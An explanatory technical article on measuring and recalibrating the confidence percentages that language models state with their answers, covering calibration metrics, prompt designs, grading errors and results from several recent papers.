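# Recalibrating the confidence percentages that language models state

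## What a stated percentage claims and how it is checked

Recalibrating stated confidence means correcting the percentages that language models attach to their answers. Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia and the probability that its answer is right, and it replies "Canberra, 95%". The 95% is the model's *stated confidence*, which most papers call verbalized confidence. Such numbers are usually too high. Someone who has graded a few hundred of the model's earlier answers may know that only about 80% of those marked 95% were right, and can read the new 95% as about 80%.

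A stated confidence of 95% is a claim that, of all the answers to which the model attaches that percentage, 95 in every 100 are correct. A single answer therefore provides almost no evidence about whether the percentage is right. If a model names Canberra as the capital of Australia with 95% confidence, the answer is correct, but it would fit a stated 60% nearly as well. A wrong answer would not refute the 95% either, since one in twenty such answers should be wrong. Even ten answers are a poor test, because a model that is right 80% of the time gets all ten right about once in nine tries. With a hundred answers at 95%, chance typically moves the number of correct ones by only about two in either direction, so a count of 80 is strong evidence that the percentage is too high.

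### Why use the written number

Stated percentages are used mainly because many commercial services return only text, as Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, and a percentage is text. They also take little compute, because one short generation can hold both the answer and the number. Two other signals of confidence are token probabilities and agreement across repeated samples. Token probabilities are the probabilities that the model assigns to the pieces of text in its answer, and they are divided among different wordings when the same claim can be worded in many ways. Agreement is the share of several answers to one question that match. It often separates right answers from wrong ones better than a stated percentage does, but it takes several times as much compute.

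The method joins two lines of work. The older one concerns classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories and give a probability with each choice. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a 5-layer image classifier of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on the same pictures. The small network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy. The large network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy. A one-parameter correction, fitted to held-out examples after training, worked surprisingly well on most of the paper's datasets.

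Those confidences came from the networks' internal scores. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained a model to state its confidence in text. They fine-tuned OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on about 10,000 arithmetic questions, pairing each of GPT-3's own answers with its success rate on questions of that type. The resulting model could answer 952 − 55 with "897" and add "61%", and it stayed moderately calibrated on kinds of question absent from its training. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Claude and Llama 2 for percentages without fine-tuning them, then applied the one-parameter correction from the classifier literature to the stated percentages.

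### Measuring the percentages

Take an invented sample of 200 graded answers in which the model used only three percentages.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% | 15 points |
| 80% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 60% | 40 | 22 | 55% | 5 points |

Write p for the stated confidence as a number between 0 and 1, and y for the outcome, 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The model is *calibrated* if, for every value c that it uses,

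P(y = 1 | p = c) = c.

The sample fails this at all three values. A *reliability diagram* plots stated confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The sample's points are (0.95, 0.80), (0.80, 0.70) and (0.60, 0.55), all below the diagonal, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues note that the diagram does not show how many answers each point represents, so a large gap may be based on very few.

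*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. It sorts the n answers into groups by confidence, commonly ten bins of equal width, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − average confidence_b|.

For the sample, this gives 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.115. Papers do not all compute ECE the same way (Tian and colleagues describe a version that squares the gaps), so small differences between their ECE figures mean little. A system can also have a perfect ECE even if its percentages don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Tian and colleagues illustrate this with a coin flip, since a system that guesses at random on yes-or-no questions and always gives 50% has a perfect ECE.

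The *Brier score* is harder to satisfy. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (p − y)².

A right answer at 95% adds 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.9025. The sample's Brier score is 0.207. If the three percentages became 80, 70 and 55, the ECE on these answers would drop to zero, but the Brier score would only fall to 0.193. Lin and colleagues note that, in general, perfect calibration does not bring this score to zero. The remaining score comes from percentages that do not separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones very well. Reporting only ECE therefore makes recalibration look more effective than it is.

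*Log loss*, also called negative log-likelihood, punishes confident mistakes more heavily:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [y · ln p + (1 − y) · ln(1 − p)].

The log loss for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a stated confidence of 95%, 4.6 at 99%, and infinite at 100%. Models often write 100%, so those values have to be lowered slightly before log loss is computed. The sample's log loss is 0.650 with the stated percentages and 0.571 with the corrected ones. Expected log loss is lowest when the probabilities are the true ones, so it is a natural target for fitting a correction.

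The last measure ignores the size of the numbers altogether. *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

AUROC = P(p_correct > p_wrong) + ½ · P(p_correct = p_wrong).

A value of 0.5 means that the percentages carry no information about which answers are right, and 1 means perfect separation. The sample has 144 correct and 56 wrong answers, which make 8,064 pairs. The correct answer has the higher percentage in 3,636 of them and ties in 2,752, so the AUROC is 0.62. (The column headed "AUC" in Tian and colleagues is a different quantity, the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered.)

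### Level and order

ECE measures whether the percentages are at the right level, and AUROC measures whether right answers get higher percentages than wrong ones. Xiong and colleagues report cases where GPT-4 did well on one measure and poorly on the other. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic word problems, GPT-4 with a plain prompt had an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.81. Its percentages were far too high, but right answers tended to get the higher ones. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy rose to 93.6% and the model gave every answer 100%, so the ECE fell to 0.064. But because every answer had the same percentage, the AUROC was 0.5 by definition, and the percentages could not help a user decide which answers to double-check.

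A highly accurate model can still fail to give its right answers higher percentages than its wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), the 12-billion-parameter model Gemma3-12B got 89.2% of the science questions in the ARC benchmark right, but its AUROC was 0.509, close to the chance level of 0.5. The 1-billion-parameter version had an ECE of 0.687 on ARC, which a fitted curve with two parameters reduced to 0.030, although models of that size had AUROCs close to 0.5. After such a correction, nearly every answer gets a percentage close to the model's average accuracy, so the percentages are calibrated but do little to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

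Recalibration adjusts how high or low the stated percentages are. A correction that keeps higher percentages above lower ones cannot change the ranking of the answers, so the AUROC in the invented sample is 0.62 both before and after. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) advise reporting a ranking measure such as AUROC alongside ECE, and this seems close to obligatory for work on recalibration.

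### From graded answers to a map

The procedure has five steps.

1. Collect answers with percentages. Put a set of questions to the model with a fixed *elicitation prompt*, the instruction that asks for an answer and its stated confidence.
2. Grade each answer as right or wrong.
3. Fit a *calibration map*, a function from stated confidence to estimated probability of being correct, on part of the graded answers. That part is the *calibration set*. The map is usually *monotone*, meaning that a higher stated confidence never gets a lower output.
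4. Test the map on the other graded answers, comparing the measures above before and after.
5. Apply it to the percentages on new, ungraded answers.

For the invented sample, the simplest map is a table that turns 95 into 80, 80 into 70 and 60 into 55. Step 4 matters because a table built this way always has an ECE of exactly zero on the answers used to build it. Tian and colleagues split their data into five parts, fitted the correction on one part and measured it on the other four, repeating this for each part. The fitted parameter was fairly stable across the parts.

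Recalibration leaves the model unchanged, and fitting the map requires only the model's text output and grades for its answers. The method also depends on later questions resembling the graded ones. Guo and colleagues explicitly assume that the fitting set and the test set come from the same distribution, so a map fitted on trivia questions is not guaranteed to work for tax law.

### Grading free text, and what grading errors do

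Step 2 is easy for multiple-choice questions. With free text, somebody has to decide whether "JFK" matches a reference answer of "John F. Kennedy". Requiring an exact match marks many correct answers wrong. Kim and Kang compared exact matching with a looser rule, which accepts an answer if either string contains the other, across five models and three question sets. Exact matching lowered measured accuracy by 0.106 on average. Average stated confidence was already above accuracy in all 15 combinations of model and question set, so the stricter rule made the models look more overconfident by the same amount, even though their answers and stated percentages hadn't changed.

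The common alternative is to have a second language model grade the answers. Tian and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to judge whether an answer was equivalent to the reference, but switched to GPT-4 for TriviaQA because GPT-3.5 disagreed too often with a human there. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Of the 61 that used automated grading, only 14 compared the grader with human judgement. A model's verdict is also partly random, as *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) stresses, and most earlier work ignored this.

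A grader's mistakes go straight into the map. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, describe a grader by its sensitivity q₁, the chance that it passes a correct answer, and its specificity q₀, the chance that it fails a wrong one. If the true accuracy is θ, the expected share of passes is

(q₀ + q₁ − 1) · θ + (1 − q₀).

They derive this for a model's overall accuracy, but it also holds for the answers at one stated percentage if the grader errs at the same rates there. With their illustrative values, q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.7, the true accuracies of 80, 70 and 55% in the invented sample appear as 78, 72 and 63%. The map becomes flatter because it slightly understates the accuracy of the strongest answers and clearly overstates that of the weakest, which shrinks the gap between them from 25 points to 15.

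Those grades would also make confidence look worse at ranking answers, with the sample's AUROC near 0.57 instead of 0.62. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) call AUROC "noisy but unbiased" when grading errors are independent of confidence, though they acknowledge that scores may regress toward 0.5. The arithmetic here suggests that "unbiased" is too generous a description, because such errors favour no method by design but lower a high AUROC more than one near 0.5. Ilia and Aziz saw this in practice. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 TriviaQA questions, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 under human grading, the best of seven confidence scores. Under automated graders that agreed well with the human, its AUROC was 0.11 lower on average.

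If q₀ and q₁ are known, θ can be recovered by subtracting 1 − q₀ from the observed share of passes and dividing the result by q₀ + q₁ − 1. Estimating the two rates requires answers that both a human and the program have graded. In an example from Lee and colleagues with the same error rates and a 30% pass rate, estimating a single accuracy with an interval narrower than 0.1 takes about 200 such answers, even with unlimited machine grading, and a recalibration map requires an accuracy estimate at every stated percentage.

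The correction fails when the grader's errors depend on the stated confidence. Santilli and colleagues warn of this when the same language model states the confidence and grades the answers. If the model has a firm misconception, it may well attach 95% to a wrong answer and then grade that answer as correct. The map then gives values that are too high for the highest stated percentages, which users rely on most. A grader from a different model family lowers that risk, though two models can share a misconception. A more direct check is to have a person grade some answers at each common percentage, especially the highest, and compare the automatic grader's error rates across those percentages.

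## Asking for the percentage: one answer, several guesses, or step by step

The prompt used to ask for a confidence percentage affects the model's answer as well as the percentage. A model asked for four guesses may settle on a different answer than it would if asked for one, and it usually gives its best guess a lower percentage. Seven kinds of prompt recur in the literature.

| Prompt | What the model has to write | Number kept |
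|---|---|---|
| One turn | Its best guess and the probability that it is correct | That probability |
| Two turns | Its best guess, then a probability in reply to a second message | The second reply |
| Several guesses | Its k best guesses, each with a probability | The highest probability, with its guess |
| Full distribution | All plausible answers, with probabilities that add up to 1 | The highest probability, with its answer |
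| Reasoning first | A step-by-step explanation, then an answer and a confidence | The final confidence |
| Reasoning about the confidence | An assessment of how likely an answer is to be right, then a number | That number |
| Multi-step | Numbered steps with a confidence in each, then an answer | The product of the step confidences |

In their one-turn prompt, Tian and colleagues ask the model for its best guess and a probability between 0.0 and 1.0, with no other words. Xiong and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 100 and explain that confidence means how likely the model thinks its answer is to be true. In one of their examples, they ask how many bolts of fibre a robe takes if it needs two of blue and half as much white, and the model replies "3, 85%".

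Asking for a probability can influence the answer if the request comes in the same turn as the question, but not if it comes in a second turn, after the model has answered. *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees* (Wang, Ma and Liu, 2025) reports that Qwen3-4B, a small open model, got 76.4% of the medical exam questions in MedQA right when it only had to answer, and 73.5% when it also had to state a confidence. GPT-4.1 scored 93.6% both ways.

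Xiong and colleagues also tried sending the second request in a separate chat, where the model sees the question and a "possible answer" with no sign that it wrote the answer. The model reasons briefly about that answer and then gives a confidence percentage. They call this self-probing and based it on the observation that people find others' mistakes more easily than their own.

Under a several-guesses prompt, a model might reply to the question about Australia's capital with "Canberra, 80%" and "Sydney, 15%". The user keeps the likeliest guess, Canberra, and its 80%. Under the full-distribution prompt of Wang and colleagues, the model gives a probability for every possible answer. Open questions have too many possible answers to list, so the model puts the leftover probability on "None of the above".

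The multi-step prompt comes from Xiong and colleagues. If the model gives confidences C₁ to Cₙ for its n steps, the number kept is

C = C₁ × C₂ × … × Cₙ.

Multiplying the confidence of five steps at 95% each gives 77%, and ten such steps give 60%. The product therefore falls when a model splits the same reasoning into more steps and gives each the same confidence, even if the reasoning is no more likely to contain a mistake.

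Tian and colleagues also had the model choose a phrase from a list, ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance", instead of stating a number. They converted each phrase into a probability using either a survey of 123 people or the model's own accuracy with that phrase on held-out questions. The second method is a calibration map for words. For ChatGPT on science questions, the ECE was 0.166 with the survey values and 0.064 with the accuracy values.

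### The 2023 comparison

Most later work on these prompts starts from experiments by Tian and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo), GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat on 1,000 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which target common misconceptions. They report two-turn and step-by-step results only for ChatGPT.

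The baseline was agreement among ten sampled answers. A single guess with a stated percentage had a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than this baseline in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. Asking for more guesses lowered the ECE further on SciQ for every model.

| Model, on SciQ | ECE, 1 guess | ECE, 2 guesses | ECE, 4 guesses | Ranking, 1 guess | Ranking, 2 guesses | Ranking, 4 guesses |
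|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.065 | 0.744 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.201 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.843 | 0.813 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.265 | 0.207 | 0.151 | 0.663 | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.776 | 0.754 | 0.711 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.196 | 0.153 | 0.105 | 0.648 | 0.667 | 0.648 |

The ranking figures are areas under the selective accuracy–coverage curve, not AUROCs. The curve plots accuracy against the share of questions answered, starting with the most confident answers. If the percentages give no information about which answers are more likely to be right, the area equals the model's overall accuracy. In the invented sample of 200 answers, the area is 0.78 and the accuracy is 0.72. So a prompt that makes the model more accurate can raise the area even if the percentages rank the answers no better than before.

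*Influences on LLM Calibration* (Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure on 12 open models, but describes coverage as the share of answers with confidence below a threshold. Taken literally, this means adding the least confident answers first, which reverses the curve. Checking the order each paper uses helps before comparing their areas.

When ChatGPT gave one guess, asking for the probability in a second turn made its calibration worse. Its ECE rose from 0.068 to 0.131 on TriviaQA, from 0.234 to 0.340 on SciQ and from 0.389 to 0.431 on TruthfulQA. With two guesses the difference was smaller, and on TriviaQA there was none. Tian and colleagues leave the cause open.

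### Do several guesses expose errors or only lower the numbers?

Tian and colleagues took the idea of listing guesses from psychology. Experiments since the 1980s have found that people become less overconfident when they consider how the opposite of their view might be true. If something similar happens in a language model, writing "Sydney" next to "Canberra" should bring out reasons for doubt, and more of them when the first guess is wrong. Wrong answers would then lose more confidence than right ones, and the ranking would improve.

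Another explanation is that only one of several competing answers can be correct, so any probability the model gives to the others reduces what it can give to the first. If it puts at least 5% on each of three alternatives, its best guess can get at most 85%, whether or not that guess is right. This would lower percentages that were too high and improve the ECE, but the ranking would not change.

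The SciQ figures fit the more mundane explanation. Asking for four guesses instead of one raised the ranking measure slightly for two models, lowered it for two and left it unchanged for Llama. The TriviaQA figures also fit. GPT-4's percentages were already close to its accuracy on TriviaQA, and asking for four guesses raised its ECE from 0.024 to 0.041. Claude 1's rose from 0.049 to 0.075.

Xiong and colleagues found a larger effect on ranking, measured by AUROC. Their GPT-3.5 results cover two exam subjects from the MMLU benchmark and StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts.

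| Question set | Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | One guess | 65.8% | 0.260 | 0.528 |
| StrategyQA | Several guesses | 61.3% | 0.140 | 0.613 |
| Professional law | One guess | 45.5% | 0.443 | 0.505 |
| Professional law | Several guesses | 42.2% | 0.167 | 0.589 |
| Business ethics | One guess | 67.0% | 0.234 | 0.552 |
| Business ethics | Several guesses | 67.0% | 0.124 | 0.733 |

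They attribute the lower ECE of their prompts largely to higher accuracy, but that can't explain the result for several guesses, where accuracy stayed level or fell. The stated percentages must have come down. If they were above accuracy throughout, the average stated confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, and it fell from about 90% in all three sets to 75%, 59% and 79%. The AUROCs also rose, though from values close to chance.

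Wang and colleagues ran the larger and more recent test, with main results for four models (two sizes of Qwen3, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3) on five question sets, three of them medical. Every prompt told the model to reason before giving its confidence, so the comparison isolates the form of the number. Two guesses gave a lower ECE than one guess in 19 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and a higher AUROC in 13. AUROC rose by only 0.01 on average, and all of that gain came from GPT-4.1, while the average across the other three models fell slightly.

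The full distribution did better than a single confidence. Its AUROC was higher in all 20 combinations, by 0.04 on average, and its ECE was lower by 0.18 on average. ECE rose in three cases, all on MedQA, where those three models got between 87% and 94% of the questions right and had little overconfidence to remove. The AUROC formula printed in the paper gives no credit for ties, so if applied as written, it would favour whichever prompt produces more varied percentages. The full distribution also takes more tokens. On MedQA, Qwen3-4B wrote 1,776 tokens per question with the full distribution and 1,234 with a single confidence.

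Mathematics was an exception. Asking Qwen3-4B for a full distribution instead of a single confidence lowered its accuracy on the competition problems in OlympiadBench from 73.4% to 67.0%, and its AUROC from 0.741 to 0.653. Wang and colleagues suggest that a calculation leads to one result, so the model has no plausible alternatives to weigh. Asking for two guesses also lowered accuracy on these problems, but AUROC rose to 0.774.

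So asking for several guesses mostly lowers the stated percentages. A calibration map can do that too, and for ChatGPT on SciQ, temperature scaling removed most of the difference in ECE between one and four guesses. The improvement in ranking is smaller but more useful, because a map that preserves order cannot provide it. When choosing a prompt for answers that will be recalibrated, AUROC and accuracy therefore matter much more than raw ECE.

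### Asking the same question several times

A user who can afford more replies can combine stated confidence with agreement. Xiong and colleagues send the same prompt several times and weight each answer by its percentage. The combined confidence in an answer is

C = (sum of the percentages on replies that give that answer) / (sum of all the percentages).

Suppose three replies give Canberra at 95, 95 and 90%, and two give Sydney at 80% each. Weighting each reply by its stated confidence gives Canberra 280/440, or 64%, while counting replies gives 60%. For GPT-3.5 with step-by-step prompts, the average AUROC over five question sets was 0.564 for a single stated confidence, 0.730 for agreement among five replies, and 0.745 for agreement weighted by confidence.

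The weights add little when they are nearly equal. If every reply has a stated confidence of 95%, the formula reduces to counting. This probably explains a result from Wang and colleagues, who sampled up to 16 replies per question. Weighting by single stated confidences did about as well as counting, while weights from two guesses or a full distribution did better.

### Reasoning before the answer

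Step-by-step prompting often makes models more accurate, but none of the three versions that Tian and colleagues tried on ChatGPT consistently lowered ECE. In the first, the model gave its reasoning, answer and probability in one reply. In the second, it gave its reasoning and answer, then the probability in a second turn. In the third, it answered first and reasoned just before giving the probability. On SciQ, the second version had an ECE of 0.323, compared with 0.340 for two turns without reasoning and 0.234 for the plain one-turn prompt.

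Xiong and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning cut GPT-3.5's ECE from 0.66 to 0.10 on the arithmetic problems of GSM8K, even though AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. ECE improved mainly because accuracy rose from 28% to 80%. On business ethics, reasoning lowered accuracy from 67% to 61%, and ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.30. Accuracy plus ECE comes to between 90 and 94% on both tasks, with and without reasoning, so the average stated percentage hardly changed. The two papers seem to disagree because reasoning helps a model far more with arithmetic than with recalling a fact.

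Asking for a confidence in each step changed average results only a little. Compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting, the multi-step prompt raised GPT-3.5's average AUROC over five question sets from 0.55 to 0.60 and left average ECE at 0.24, though ECE on GSM8K rose from 0.10 to 0.22. No prompt was best everywhere, but asking for several guesses did best on GPT-3.5, and self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. Telling the model that it was a "confident" or a "cautious" GPT made almost no difference.

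All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. Developers now train many models to write out long reasoning before they answer, typically with reinforcement learning that rewards correct final answers. Wang and colleagues cite several papers from 2025 in which reasoning improved stated confidence. But in *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) found that the training behind such models can have the opposite effect. They taught two models, of 7 and 30 billion parameters, to write their answer and confidence in a fixed format, then trained them on mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers but not accurate percentages. The smaller model's accuracy on held-out problems rose from 76% to 79%, while its AUROC fell from 0.644 to 0.502. The larger model's accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, while its AUROC fell from 0.609 to 0.528.

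With AUROCs that close to 0.5, recalibrating the percentages would have been pointless. When the reward also depended on the squared difference between confidence and outcome, AUROC reached 0.753 and 0.807. How useful a reasoning model's percentages are may depend more on whether its developer included them in the training reward than on the wording of the prompt. Two models from one company are weak evidence for this, but enough reason to measure a new reasoning model's AUROC before fitting a recalibration method.

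### Confidence before and after reasoning

A reasoning model can state a confidence at two points, and the two numbers are about different events. Write x for the question, z for the reasoning and ŷ for the answer. Before reasoning, the model can only estimate

P(correct | x),

its chance of success over all the attempts it might make at the question. Afterwards it can estimate

P(correct | x, z, ŷ),

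the chance that this particular answer is right. A model that solves a problem in half of its attempts should say 50% beforehand. If one attempt goes smoothly and the result checks out, it should say much more than 50% at the end.

Finlay and colleagues trained their two models to state two percentages in one reply, one before reasoning and one after. The target for the first was the share of correct answers among 32 attempts at the same question, and the target for the second was whether the answer in that reply was correct. Asked whose secretary Della Street was, the smaller model stated 20%, reasoned its way to Perry Mason, and ended at 90%. When it was asked what year a Colombian municipality was founded, it began at 80%, but its reasoning turned up no date. It guessed 1730, which was wrong, and ended at 30%.

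Averages over whole question sets show the same pattern. For both models on all four sets, the gap between mean confidence in right answers and in wrong answers grew after reasoning. On mathematics problems, the smaller model's mean confidence rose from 78.5% to 83.5% for those it got right and fell from 62.6% to 54.5% for those it got wrong, so the gap grew from 16 points to 29. On TriviaQA, the gap grew from 13 points to 27 for the smaller model and from 1 point to 27 for the larger.

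The larger model's early confidence was of little use because it averaged about 90% on every set, whether the answers were right or wrong. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it averaged 89.0% for right answers and 88.8% for wrong ones. The training may be partly responsible. Finlay and colleagues report that early estimates tend to collapse onto a few values when a model learns both numbers together, and they trained the larger model on the early number alone for a much shorter time. Their results therefore don't show how well a reasoning model could estimate its chances in advance, or what a model without this training would do if a prompt asked for both numbers.

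The later number is the one to recalibrate for judging an answer. The earlier one suits decisions such as whether to use computation on a question at all or pass it straight to a stronger model. Each number needs its own calibration map. One graded attempt per question is enough to fit the map for the earlier number, because chance variation in individual attempts averages out over many questions.

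### Replies without a usable number

Every prompt produces some replies that a program cannot extract a confidence from. The model may decline to answer, answer without a percentage, write "fairly sure" or "80–90%", or run out of space before it finishes reasoning. A several-guesses reply may contain too few guesses, or probabilities that add up to more than 1. A program can also misread a valid reply. For example, "1" means certainty on the 0-to-1 scale of Tian and colleagues but 1% on the 0-to-100 scale of Xiong and colleagues.

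Researchers commonly discard unusable replies. Finlay and colleagues remove replies that are malformed, in the wrong format or stuck in repetition before they compute any measure, and they do not say how many they removed. The missing count matters because, if failures are more common on hard questions, the remaining replies would make the model look more accurate than it is. This seems likely, at least for models that run out of space, since hard problems tend to need longer reasoning.

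How replies without a percentage affect a calibration map depends on how the user handles them later. Suppose 100 replies in the calibration set give 95% and 80 of them are right, while another 20 contain an answer but no percentage. If the user drops those 20, the map turns 95% into 80%, which is correct as long as the user also sets aside new replies without a percentage. But suppose the live system repeats the question whenever the percentage is missing, and the model gives 95% on the second try. If only 8 of every 20 such answers are right, then 88 of every 120 answers marked 95% are right, or about 73%. The map is then about 7 points too high, even though the model hasn't changed.

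The remedy is to treat replies without a percentage the same way in the calibration set and the live system. If the live system will retry, the calibration set should contain the replies from the retries. If it won't, "no number" can have its own entry in the map, which in this example would be 40%. Refusals contain no answer to grade, so they belong outside the map. Their count should still appear next to the map's results, since a model can raise its accuracy by declining more questions.

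A user who asks for several guesses also needs a rule for probabilities that total more than 100%. If a model gives 90% to one answer and 30% to another, the user can keep the 90% or divide it by the 120% total to get 75%. Either can work if the user applies the same rule every time. The two guesses may also be the same answer in different words, and then the highest probability understates the model's confidence in that answer.

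### What to record

A recalibration map is usable only while someone can ask the question in the same way again. This requires a record of the full prompt, including the system message, the scale, any example reply and the number of guesses. The record also needs the order of the turns, whether the second turn came in the same chat, and the order of the options for multiple-choice questions. Finlay and colleagues asked the model each GPQA question 12 times with the options shuffled, because a model may favour certain positions.

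The settings matter as much as the wording of the prompt. Tian and colleagues used gpt-3.5-turbo in June 2023, and they give the sampling parameters for each model. A record today should include the exact model version and date, the sampling temperature, any limit on length and, for a reasoning model, how much reasoning the settings allowed. It should also state which number the program kept, how it read that number and what it did when there was none. The raw replies are worth storing too, so that if the program mistakenly read "1" as 1%, researchers can correct the percentages without paying for the answers again.

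## What the raw percentages look like

A calibration map takes one number per answer, and for most models that number is one of a few round values near the top of the scale. Statisticians call this clustering *heaping*. Xiong and colleagues found in 2023 that models mostly wrote multiples of 5 between 80 and 100 on the GSM8K arithmetic problems.

Newer models do the same. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions from MMLU, GSM8K and TruthfulQA and to rate their confidence in each answer as a whole number from 0 to 100. Three values accounted for 78.2% to 92.1% of each model's responses, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 numbers. GPT-5.2 wrote 95 most often, while Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote 100 on 68.4% of the questions. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé, in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*,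 had Qwen3-32B classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its replies gave 95%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's confidence values were similarly concentrated, with and without reasoning.

Heaping leaves plenty of data for fitting a recalibration map at two or three stated percentages, but very little at the rest. It also limits how finely a user can choose a confidence cutoff. In the film-review test, setting aside the least confident 23.6% of answers left an accuracy of 97.9%. A user who wanted 98% had to set aside 39.7%, because the model stated no confidence value between those two cutoffs.

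ECE also becomes less stable. Dai and Wang report that the same GPT-5.2 replies on MMLU had an ECE of 0.082 with ten bins of equal width and 0.051 with ten bins holding equal numbers of answers. Treating each common value as its own group, as in the invented sample of 200 answers, avoids most of this problem.

### Other scales

Dai and Wang repeated their test with scales that ended at 5, 10, 20 and 50. To compare the scales they used *meta-d′*, a measure from the psychology of perception. It starts with a cut-off, such as 90% of the way up the scale. H is the share of right answers with a confidence above the cut-off, and F is the share of wrong answers above it. Then

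meta-d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F),

where Φ⁻¹ turns a share into the matching position on a standard bell curve. In the invented sample, 80 of the 144 right answers and 20 of the 56 wrong ones are at 95%, so H is 0.56, F is 0.36 and meta-d′ is about 0.5. A value of 0 means that high confidence is equally common among right and wrong answers. If a model becomes bolder about everything, H and F both rise, so in theory the difference between the two positions stays the same.

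| Model | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–20 | 0–50 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.68 | 1.75 | 1.92 | 1.80 | 1.84 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.30 | 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.44 | 1.42 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.73 | 1.60 | 1.65 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1.28 | 1.40 | 1.55 | 1.42 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.39 | 1.53 | 1.62 | 1.55 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1.08 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 1.22 | 1.35 | 1.48 | 1.38 | 1.40 |

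In these results, the 0–20 scale has the highest meta-d′ for every model. It also has the lowest ECE for the six main models, with GPT-5.2's falling from 0.08 to 0.05. Dai and Wang also report meta-d′ divided by d′. Normally, d′ measures how well someone performs the task, but the formula they print for it also uses the confidence scores, so it is unclear what the ratio means.

Raising the bottom of the scale made the percentages less informative. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models kept writing numbers near 100 instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's meta-d′ fell to 1.38. The models still preferred round numbers when the range was unusual, but less strongly. On a scale from 3 to 38, multiples of 5 made up between 58% and 68% of each model's replies, although they are only seven of the 36 whole numbers in that range. Up to 21% of the replies were clearly outside the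 range.

The paper's figures do not all fit together, which is a reason to doubt the advantage of the 0–20 scale. Gemini reportedly got 78% of all questions right and 79% of those on which it wrote 100. This means that 100 covered about 69% of its right answers and 65% of its wrong ones. Even if its other percentages separated right from wrong perfectly, its AUROC could not exceed

(1 − 0.65) + ½ × 0.69 × 0.65 ≈ 0.57,

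but Dai and Wang report 0.79. They also give a gap between each model's most common value and its accuracy at that value. For all six models, this gap grows by exactly 4 points from MMLU to GSM8K and by exactly 4 more from GSM8K to TruthfulQA, which would be a strange coincidence in measured data. The heaping itself is well supported, because other researchers found it independently. The advantage of 0–20 needs replication.

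The scale is still easy to try. Each step is worth 5 percentage points, so it can express most of the values models write on a 0–100 scale. However, a map fitted on one scale needs checking before use on the other.

### Easy questions and hard ones

The gap between confidence and accuracy depends heavily on how hard the questions are. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested four OpenAI reasoning models on GSM8K and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions that academics and other experts wrote for Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety.

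| Model | Accuracy, GSM8K | Average confidence, GSM8K | Accuracy, Last Exam | Average confidence, Last Exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 96.4% | 100% | 8.0% | 93% |
| o3-mini | 96.2% | 100% | 13.4% | 96% |
| o4-mini | 96.9% | 99% | 18.1% | 77% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 84% | 20.3% | 55% |

Between the easy set and the hard one, o1's accuracy fell by 88 points and its average confidence by only 7. Its percentages were almost right on GSM8K because it got nearly everything right there. (Dai and Wang give GPT-5.2, a later model, an accuracy of only 78% on GSM8K, which is another reason to treat their figures with caution.)

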